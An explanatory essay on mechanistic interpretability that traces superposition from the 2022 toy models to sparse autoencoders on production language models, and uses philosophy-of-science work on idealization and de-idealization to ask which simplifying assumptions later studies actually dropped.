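# From toy models of superposition to sparse autoencoders on production language models: which simplifying assumptions were removed

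## Neurons, features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. One of the field's central ideas since 2022 has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions by letting the stored signals overlap. Its best-known tool over the same period has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to separate these signals. Researchers first demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained on invented data. Within two years they were training SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and on Gemma 2, Google's open-weight model family.

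### What a transformer layer computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a form suited to reverse engineering. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, which starts as a fixed code for that token and passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one token at a time. Both layers read from the residual stream and add their results back into it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting code and everything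 the layers have written so far. After the last block, a final step turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron has a list of input weights, one for each number in the residual stream. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, which gives the dot product of the two lists. The neuron then adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the stream held only the two numbers (2, −1), and the neuron had weights (0.5, 0.3) and a constant of −0.2, its output would be 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. The layer multiplies a second list of weights by this output and adds the result to the stream.

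An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. In an MLP layer, it has one entry per neuron, and because the ReLU acts on each entry separately, it makes sense to ask what a single entry represents. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything by itself, because one could rotate all the stream's directions, together with the weights that read from and write to them, without changing the model's behavior. A single MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the combined output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

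Interpreting a network one neuron at a time partly worked in image models, where some neurons fire for curves and others for dog snouts. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing this neuron fire is not enough to tell which of the four is in the input. A strong connection from it to a later neuron is also hard to interpret, because the connection could belong to any of the four. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* lists polysemantic neurons as one of the two main obstacles to reading a network's weights like a computer program. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000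 neurons of the older GPT-2, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity, according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

### Features as directions, and how they interfere

If single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, the alternative interpretability researchers propose is the feature, a property of the input that a network is assumed to represent as a separate unit, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this sentence is a question". Experimenters know the features in synthetic data because they put them there, but the features in a language model are hypothetical, and nobody has a list of them.

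According to the linear representation hypothesis, in the version popularized by *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the directions add up. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, with another term for each further feature. Only this sum has to be linear. The network can use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out whether a feature is present, such as whether a text is a question. The usual illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Such analogies are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75%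 of them on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. The survey also separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, since a feature that is not a direction contradicts only the strong form.

The superposition hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles to each other. This causes interference, the false signal that one feature produces in the reading of another when their directions overlap.

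Three features in two dimensions are enough to see this. Place their directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle: W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and W₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Each has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, take the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction, then apply the ReLU. With every active feature at strength 1, the results are these:

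| Active features | Activation vector | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, then about one in twenty of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half the time, 57% do. The superposition hypothesis therefore needs sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. For three equally sparse and equally important features,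 Elhage and colleagues give the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement.

The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons could arise. If its horizontal axis is a neuron, that neuron's activation increases with feature 1 and decreases with the other two.

Features can overlap without interfering. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish the direction in which a network writes a feature from the direction along which a later layer reads it, and define interference as the dot product of one feature's reading direction with another's writing direction. Two features in two dimensions can have writing directions that are not perpendicular and still be read without interference, if each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's writing direction. With three features in two dimensions, some interference remains whatever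 the reading directions. In spaces with many dimensions, it can be small. Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for a layer to store m features linearly and allow linear reading within a fixed error when at most k are present at once, and that the true requirement is not far below that. Because the bound depends on m only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, as long as few occur together.

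Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so the possibility of superposition does not establish that it causes them. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's prediction is split evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the prediction is always split between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

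In late 2026, researchers returned to neurons as a unit of analysis. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons in image models. Using current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected in the same article that a partial account of a neuron is hard to turn into a complete one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write into the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two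 unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This result concerns single occasions, so a neuron could still serve different purposes in different texts. Even so, the premise that neurons are unreadable, which led researchers to look for another unit, is less secure than it was in 2022.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Unlike neurons, which can be inspected directly, feature directions have to be found. An SAE searches for them by learning to reconstruct activation vectors from a few parts. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a corresponding direction and adds up the results. The hidden units are called latents, and the set of directions, one for each latent, is called the dictionary.

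If an SAE has six latents whose directions are the three axes and their opposites, the activation vector (3, −2, 0.4) has dot products of 3 and −3 with the first axis and its opposite, −2 and 2 with the second pair, and 0.4 and −0.4 with the third. The encoder sets the negative values to zero and, in this example, also any value below a threshold of 0.5. Two latents stay active, with values 3 and 2, and the decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, −1, 0) = (3, −2, 0). The missing 0.4 is the reconstruction error. A real SAE learns its directions during training, which adjusts the encoder and decoder over billions of activation vectors to keep both the reconstruction error and the activity of the latents low.

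The earlier papers called the latents features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latent" for what the SAE has learned and reserves "feature" for what the language model is supposed to contain. The distinction matters because training an SAE produces latents, but whether they match anything in the model is an open question.

Researchers judge SAEs mainly by four numbers. The first is the average number of active latents per token, often written L0, which is 2 in the example. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an L0 below 300 for each of its three SAEs, which had between 1 million and 34 million latents.

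Variance explained compares an SAE's squared reconstruction error with the squared error of always guessing the average activation vector. An SAE that does no better than that guess scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for their SAEs.

Loss recovered measures how much the language model's predictions suffer when the rebuilt vector replaces the original one. Zero per cent means as much damage as setting the layer's output to zero, and 100% means none. If the model's loss were 3.00 normally, 4.00 with the layer zeroed and 3.21 with the SAE in place, the loss recovered would be 79%. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for their main SAE and 94.5% for one with 131,072 latents. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the increase in loss, and their results show that it can differ between SAEs with similar variance explained. Their SAEs left about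 the same share of variance unexplained wherever in a layer they were trained, but those trained on the residual stream increased the loss more, probably because every later layer depends on the stream and small errors in it spread.

The last number is the share of dead latents, which never become active on a large sample of text. Over 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That left roughly 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents in use.

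None of these numbers measures how well the latents match the model's true features, because nobody knows what those are for a language model. In their early work, Bricken and colleagues checked this on toy models, where the true features are known. Lieberum and colleagues state that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

### From invented data to production models

Superposition research moved from toy models to large language models over four studies. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic sparse features and showed that superposition occurs in these networks. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer trained on real text. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues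 released more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest.

A bigger network does not by itself remove any of the toy model's simplifying assumptions, even though the order of the studies suggests steady progress towards realism. The toy networks of 2022 stored their features as sums of a few fixed directions by construction, and the SAEs of 2024 still rebuild every activation vector as such a sum. We therefore need to check which assumptions each study dropped.

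## What counts as removing an idealization

We need a standard for deciding whether a later study dropped an assumption. Philosophers of science have debated that standard for decades, mostly with examples from physics, biology and economics. They call a deliberate distortion in a model an idealization, and the omission of a detail without misdescribing it an abstraction. A gas model that omits the container's colour is abstract in that respect, while one that treats molecules as having no size is idealized, because real molecules have size. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the London Underground map as an everyday example. The map leaves out detail, but it also straightens tunnels that are rarely straight.

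De-idealization can mean correcting the distortion or showing that a conclusion reached with it still holds in a more realistic model. In the second case, scientists may well keep using the simpler model. Philosophers disagree about how often either is possible and whether it is worth attempting.

### The ideal gas law and its correction

Ernan McMullin gave the classic account of what he called Galilean idealization in 1985. Scientists simplify a problem so that they can do the calculations, then gradually put the complications back. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, McMullin required that the simplifications be replaceable, at least in principle, as science progresses. One of his examples, which Luo and Chua retell in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr treated the electron with Newtonian mechanics,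 although it moves at a noticeable fraction of the speed of light. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His model accounted for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum and reduced to Bohr's for electrons much slower than light, so Bohr's energy levels were not a product of ignoring relativity.

Leszek Nowak called a similar procedure concretization. An idealized law holds only under certain conditions, for example that some disturbing factor is zero. The scientist drops these conditions step by step and corrects the law each time. According to Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019), Nowak thought the process normally ends in an approximation, in which the scientist drops all the remaining conditions together and accepts deviations up to some threshold.

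The standard illustration is the ideal gas law. For n moles of gas at pressure P, volume V and temperature T, it reads

PV = nRT,

where R is a constant that is the same for all gases. The law treats the molecules as taking up no room and exerting no forces on each other. Johannes van der Waals's equation corrects both distortions:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

The constant b is the volume that a mole of molecules takes up, so V − nb is the volume left for them to move in. The constant a stands for the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure on the walls. Both constants differ from gas to gas. If both are zero, the equation becomes PV = nRT again.

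Nobody can set the constants of a real gas to zero, but they matter less as the gas becomes less dense. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol² and b about 0.043 L/mol. One mole at 300 kelvin in 25 litres has a pressure of 0.994 bar by van der Waals's equation and 0.998 bar by the ideal law, a difference of 0.4%. In half a litre, the pressures are 40.0 and 49.9 bar, so the ideal law's figure is 25% higher. Physicists can therefore use the limit to find where the simpler law is reliable, which is at low pressure and high temperature.

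Van der Waals's equation also distorts reality by treating molecules as hard, featureless spheres, and its numerical predictions are known to be inaccurate. Luo and Chua still count it as more realistic than the ideal gas law because it fits real gases better and predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

### When more detail does not help

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg hold in *Idealization* (2014) that each kind has its own justification, and the three differ in what they imply about adding detail back.

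A Galilean idealization is temporary, and scientists expect to restore the missing detail later. Robert Batterman found this paradoxical, since the prospect of removing such an idealization is what justifies it. A minimalist model contains only the core causes of a phenomenon. Adding detail may make its predictions more accurate but does not improve the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models of the same system because no single one serves every purpose, and they do not expect to refine one until it replaces the others. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that biology needs a fourth kind of idealization for models such as the Hawk-Dove game, in which imaginary animals either fight over a resource or give way.

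The same model can fall under more than one heading. Sullivan treats the ideal gas law as minimalist, following Michael Strevens, for whom an explanation should contain only what makes a difference to the outcome. Setting the forces between molecules to zero then marks them as irrelevant in a hot, thin gas. Physicists can check this by deriving the virial equation from statistical mechanics. The equation extends the ideal law with as many correction terms as they like, and under these conditions each further term contributes less. The ideal gas law can therefore be de-idealized, but on this view it remains the better explanation, because the more accurate equation obscures what matters.

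Batterman went further and called adding detail to a minimal model "self-defeating". A central case in this debate is matter near a critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. Chemically different fluids follow the same mathematical laws there, and so do magnets. As Rice explains in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* (2019), physicists account for this with the renormalization group, a technique that repeatedly replaces a system's description with a coarser one that has fewer variables. Descriptions of different fluids converge on the same end point, so their microscopic differences cannot explain the behaviour they share. Adding one fluid's chemistry back into the model would add nothing to that explanation.

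Physicists have a calculation showing that the details are irrelevant in this case. A model's simplicity alone is not evidence of that. Anyone who regards the toy model of superposition as a minimal model needs a comparable demonstration that the details it leaves out do not matter.

### Why corrections are hard to make one at a time

McMullin and Nowak both describe a model as if it were a list of assumptions that scientists can cross off one at a time. Knuuttila and Morgan argue that models are much less flexible, because their parts often depend on each other, so changing one disturbs the rest. Some assumptions only make the mathematics work, and it is unclear what correcting them would mean. Economists may assume, for instance, that the values people place on a good are distributed continuously over a range. Anna Alexandrova asked whether a discrete distribution would be any more realistic,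 given that people may not form their valuations by drawing from a probability distribution at all.

Scientists often begin with a simple model, so they have no earlier, more detailed model to restore when they remove an idealization. The toy networks of 2022 are an example, since nobody had a list of a language model's features to simplify.

Knuuttila and Morgan describe four activities in place of reversal: concretizing, reformulating, recomposing and situating. Their example starts with utility, an economist's term for the value a person gets from a good, and ends with the quality-adjusted life year, a measure health services use to compare treatments.

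- Concretizing fills an abstract concept with content. Health economists have to decide what utility means for a patient, for example the patient's preference for one treatment over another, or the patient's need to survive.
- Reformulating changes the mathematical form. The economists put a patient's quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) with equal steps. This makes treatments comparable, but it introduces a new idealization, because a step near death may not be worth the same as a step near full health.
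- Recomposing adds causes that the simple model left out, such as age, nationality and family circumstances. These are unlikely to be independent of each other, so the economist cannot simply add up their separate effects.
- Situating fits the model to one place and purpose, such as deciding on kidney dialysis within a particular country's health service. A different treatment or country needs a new fit.

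Recomposing is especially difficult because "other things equal" covers three conditions, which Marcel Boumans separated. A modeller may treat a factor as absent although it has an influence, neglect it because it is small, or include it but hold it constant. To correct the model, a factor treated as absent has to be added, and it may change the effects of the factors already there. Neglected factors may each be harmless alone but matter in combination. A factor held constant has to be allowed to vary, which can be as easy as replacing an average with a probability distribution.

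Removing an idealization can also be very hard. The economist Frank Knight gave the people in his model perfect knowledge and perfect foresight, but he came to see this idealized economic man as a slot machine without intelligence. A person who lacks perfect knowledge has to reason, so a model without these assumptions would need an account of reasoning, which the original did not.

Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that there is no precise way to talk about degrees of idealization. If they are right, calling one study of neural networks more realistic than another means little until someone names the assumption on which the studies differ.

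Rice raises a more basic objection to many defences of idealized models, which hold that a model's true parts explain the phenomenon while its false parts distort only what is irrelevant. This requires that the real system divide into relevant and irrelevant features, that the model divide into accurate and inaccurate parts, and that the accurate parts correspond to the relevant features. Rice argues that many of the best scientific models fail the second or third requirement.

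Rice's first example is again the ideal gas law. He lists six idealizing assumptions behind it, including that the molecules' velocities are statistically independent. Physicists need this assumption to apply the central limit theorem, which gives them the bell curve from which they work out the distribution of molecular speeds. Rice therefore thinks no accurate part of the law remains once the idealizations are removed.

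Another of his examples is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. If two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, the model predicts that the three possible pairs will have frequencies p², 2pq and q² in every later generation. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, these are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The derivation requires an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. In any finite population, chance changes the frequencies. The model therefore distorts population size, which makes a difference, and the stable frequencies depend on that distortion.

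According to Rice, such models can still explain a real system if both show the same large-scale patterns, even for different underlying reasons. Scientists may rely on this match before anyone has explained it, but they need evidence that it exists.

Van der Waals's equation only partly answers this objection. It drops two of Rice's six assumptions and shows where the ideal gas law is wrong and by how much, but it does not identify any true part of that law. For many purposes physicists do not need one, since they can know where a law is reliable even if they cannot divide it into true and false parts.

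### Less demanding standards

Peruzzi and Cevolani (2022), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, dispute the claim that economists do not de-idealize their models. They start with the simplest Bertrand model of competition, in which two firms sell identical products and can undercut each other, so the price falls to the cost of production. They then discuss two models that replace idealized assumptions in this one with more realistic ones, and conclude that de-idealization is both possible and widely used. Three models from one branch of economics are good evidence that it is possible, but weaker evidence that it is widely used.

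Luo and Chua argue that the critics have attacked an extreme version of de-idealization, in which scientists must work back to a complete representation of the world. Nobody has such a representation, even in physics. But scientists can show that an idealized model is close to something more realistic, which may itself contain idealizations. How close it has to be, and in what respects, depends on the purpose. A stick figure is good enough for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions.

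An idealization can also fail because of what the model is used for. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that saved computation by assuming nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. Its users wanted to know where the pollution came from, and this assumption led the model to attribute too much of it to farms. The modellers later removed the 5-kilometre limit.

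Luo and Chua describe three strategies. The most rigorous is intra-model de-idealization, which varies a parameter within one family of equations, as with van der Waals's constants. However, a model's properties sometimes change abruptly when the parameter reaches its limit. For example, the cosmological constant describes a uniform curvature of empty spacetime. As it shrinks to zero, the energy changes discontinuously at the limit, so in that respect curved spacetimes do not converge on the flat one.

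In inter-model de-idealization, researchers look for the same result in a different kind of model. The earliest models of black holes were exact solutions of Einstein's equations, which physicists could find only by assuming perfect symmetry. These solutions contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite, and physicists long suspected that the symmetry had produced them. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities arise even without perfect symmetry. Their theorems assumed that surfaces that trap light exist, and in 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou showed that such surfaces form under general conditions.

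No parameter connects these models, and even the definition of a singularity changed, from infinite curvature to a path through spacetime that ends and cannot continue. It is therefore a matter of judgement whether the two definitions describe the same thing, and the answer determines whether the original result still holds. Luo and Chua accept that they do, because both mark where the theory's description of spacetime breaks down.

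The comparison can also involve two fields of physics. To define the energy of gravitational waves precisely, physicists must assume that spacetime is flat at infinity. Gomes and Rovelli, whose argument Luo and Chua use as their example, showed that the relevant quantity barely changes at a large but finite distance. The same correction works for electromagnetic waves, which uncontroversially carry energy.

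Measurement de-idealization is judged by comparing predictions with data. To a first approximation, Newton's theory of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's elongated orbit turns. When Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation to second order, the discrepancy disappeared. Luo and Chua's criterion is a sustained pattern in which refinements bring predictions closer to a range of measurements. Bohr's model eventually failed this test because discrepancies remained after many refinements.

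The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, had the opposite history. Physicists dismissed it for decades as a mathematical curiosity, then took it seriously in the 1960s, when new measurements near critical points became available. For one quantity, experiments suggested about 4.2. Older theories gave 3 and the Ising model gave 5.2, only slightly closer. Later refinements and experiments improved the agreement, and that trend supports the model more than the first comparison does.

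Luo and Chua grant that a stricter philosopher might not call this last strategy de-idealization. The strategy also requires measurements of the quantity being modeled, and interpretability researchers have no such measurements of a language model's features.

### Idealization in explanations of AI systems

Philosophers have discussed idealization in AI mainly in connection with older explanation methods, such as LIME. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a simple linear formula to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. It might show that an applicant's high debt was the main reason a system advised against a loan. According to Sullivan, Fleisher argued in 2022 that such methods are minimalist idealizations, because they simplify the system and pick out what made the difference to its decision.

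Sullivan objects that a method can aim at this without achieving it, and proposes tests. One requires the explanation model to give the same output as the AI system for every input. In the research she cites, the best method reached only about 85% agreement. Another, which researchers can apply to one decision at a time, is to remove the inputs that the method identifies as irrelevant and check that the system's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that did this, but researchers had built systems for which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, failed to reveal the most important input. Either test can be loosened to require success only with a probability above some threshold. That may be enough for finding faults in a system, but not for telling a person why it turned them down. Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail as idealizations.

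The same tests apply to SAEs. Loss recovered, which compares a language model's predictions with and without the SAE's reconstruction, is a graded version of the first test. It has the same weakness, because an explanation can match the model's outputs without identifying why the model produces them.

Sullivan also distinguishes how an AI system idealizes the world from how an explanation method idealizes the AI system. This distinction matters for SAEs because they are models of another model's activity. A researcher can drop an assumption about the network by replacing a toy network with a real language model, but still study that model with a tool that relies on the same assumption.

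In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss superposition and features in terms of mechanism and representation rather than idealization. They point out that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the part of the network that represents it. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and would judge a proposed division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. None of the philosophical works discussed above analyses the path from toy models of superposition to SAEs on production models.

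### Three questions for each later study

These debates suggest three questions to ask at each step from the toy model onwards, but no single agreed test.

Which named assumption changed? Once we have named it, four verdicts are possible:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | The later study no longer makes the assumption. | Sommerfeld stopped treating the electron's motion as non-relativistic. |
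| Replaced | Another simplification has taken its place. | Van der Waals exchanged molecules without size for hard spheres. |
| Moved into the method | The measuring tool makes the assumption, and the model under study does not. | A health scale with equal steps yields evenly spaced scores, even if patients' experience does not come in equal steps. |
| Kept | The later study still makes the assumption and does not test it. | Sommerfeld, like Bohr, treated the proton as having no internal structure. |

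John Earman's principle, which Luo and Chua cite, is that an effect is not genuine if it disappears once the idealizations are gone. To apply it, researchers have to look for the earlier result again under the new conditions, as physicists did with singularities. A study that removes an assumption and then investigates something else is more realistic in that respect, but it provides no evidence about whether the earlier result depended on the assumption.

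If the simpler model is a limiting case of the richer one, we learn where the simpler model is reliable and how quickly it becomes inaccurate elsewhere. Progress is possible without such a limit, as the work on black holes showed. Finding the limit requires a quantity that researchers can vary, as a and b vary from gas to gas. In experiments on synthetic data, one candidate is the correlation between features, which the experimenter can reduce to zero.

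## The 2022 toy model and its assumptions

Elhage and colleagues chose every property of their synthetic data, so they could change how rare, important and correlated the features were and observe when superposition appeared. The toy model is a small family of networks. The main one is trained to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list of numbers and then restore the original list.

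### Data, network and loss

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. We write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active. Elhage and colleagues pictured x as the activity of a much larger, imaginary network in which each feature has its own neuron. The toy network has to fit that activity into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. It does this in two steps:

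h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The network estimates each feature's value as in the triangle example, except that it adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) before applying the ReLU and learns the directions and biases during training.

Training minimises the average over all inputs of

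L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance. An error on a feature with importance 1 counts ten times as much as the same error on a feature with importance 0.1.

With five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, how many features the network stores depends on their sparsity. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. The linear model, which has no ReLU, keeps only the most important features at every level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20.

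### Feature benefit and interference

The loss shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. In the linear model, the output for feature j is

x′ⱼ = ‖Wⱼ‖²xⱼ + Σᵢ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + bⱼ,

where ‖Wⱼ‖ is the length of Wⱼ and the sum runs over all the other features. The bias can correct for the features' average values, so only deviations from the average matter. Since the features are independent, the product of two different features' deviations averages to zero. If all features have the same variance, the expected loss is therefore proportional to

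Σⱼ Iⱼ(1 − ‖Wⱼ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

Elhage and colleagues call the first term feature benefit and the second interference. The first shrinks as the network represents more features with directions of length 1. The second grows whenever the angle between two directions is smaller or larger than 90 degrees.

In the linear model, this trade-off never favours superposition. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a short proof for equally important features. The loss measures how far the matrix WᵀW is from the identity matrix, which would return every input unchanged. It is proportional to Σ(1 − λ)², where the λ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Since W has only m rows, at most m of the n eigenvalues are nonzero, and each zero eigenvalue adds 1 to the sum. The sum is therefore at least n − m for any W. A network that gives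 m features a dimension each and drops the rest reaches this minimum, so overlapping directions can match this loss but not reduce it. If the importances differ, the linear model keeps the m most important features.

The ReLU changes the second term. For an input with a single active feature of value 1, the loss becomes, summed over the possible choices of that feature,

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)².

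A negative dot product now causes no error, as in the triangle example, and neither does a small positive one if a negative bias cancels it. In the pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so only the neighbours cause error. The trained network has a slightly negative bias, which removes some of this error but also weakens the true readings, and its directions are longer than 1 to compensate. Interference still occurs in inputs with several active features, but these inputs become rarer as the features become sparser.

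Other nonlinear functions can have a similar effect. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with odd powers, such as the cube, and allowed feature values to be negative. Such a network can reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pm without overlap, and by an amount proportional to pm³ with overlap and the cube, if the features are numerous and sparse enough.

### Two features in one dimension

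The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand.

One option is to store feature 1 and drop feature 2, using the bias to output feature 2's average value. Feature 1 then adds nothing to the loss, and feature 2 adds its variance. The average of x₂² is p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. The average of x₂ is p/2, so the loss is p/3 − p²/4.

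The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with W₁ = 1, W₂ = −1 and no bias. The hidden number is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both readings are correct. If both are active, with values 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

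| p | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. For sparser features, superposition has the lower loss, and its advantage grows with sparsity because its loss falls with p² rather than p.

The result also depends on how a network reads the hidden number. Shi, Li and colleagues (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026) point out that any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the unexplained share approaches zero as p does, and by the formulas above it is about 5% at p = 0.1.

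### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues then varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, while the first kept an importance of 1. They also varied how often the features were active. For each combination they trained ten networks and discarded the worst. The second feature ended up absent, in superposition, or with the dimension to itself.

The hand calculation extends to this case. If the second feature has importance I, storing both costs (1 + I)p²/6. For I below 1, the alternative is to drop the second feature, at a cost of I(p/3 − p²/4). Superposition is better when

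p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the network therefore puts it in superposition only when p is below 0.16, and otherwise drops it. If the second feature is ten times as important as the first, the threshold is again 0.16, but above it the network gives the dimension to the second feature and drops the first.

The best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross, which Elhage and colleagues compared to a phase change in physics. They hoped that if superposition has a sharp boundary, a network may have none at all under some conditions.

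The hand calculation compares only a few fixed arrangements, while a trained network can adjust its weights freely. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature network exactly, without the bias, in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with the paper. He found an additional solution in which both weights are about 1/√2 and have the same sign. The network then outputs half the sum of the two features for each of them, so it cannot distinguish them. This "confused feature" solution occurs when both features are important and often active. If they are equally important, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the p/3 loss from dropping a feature without a bias to fill in the average. McGrath also found that some of the transitions are smooth, which explains a blurred region in the phase diagram.

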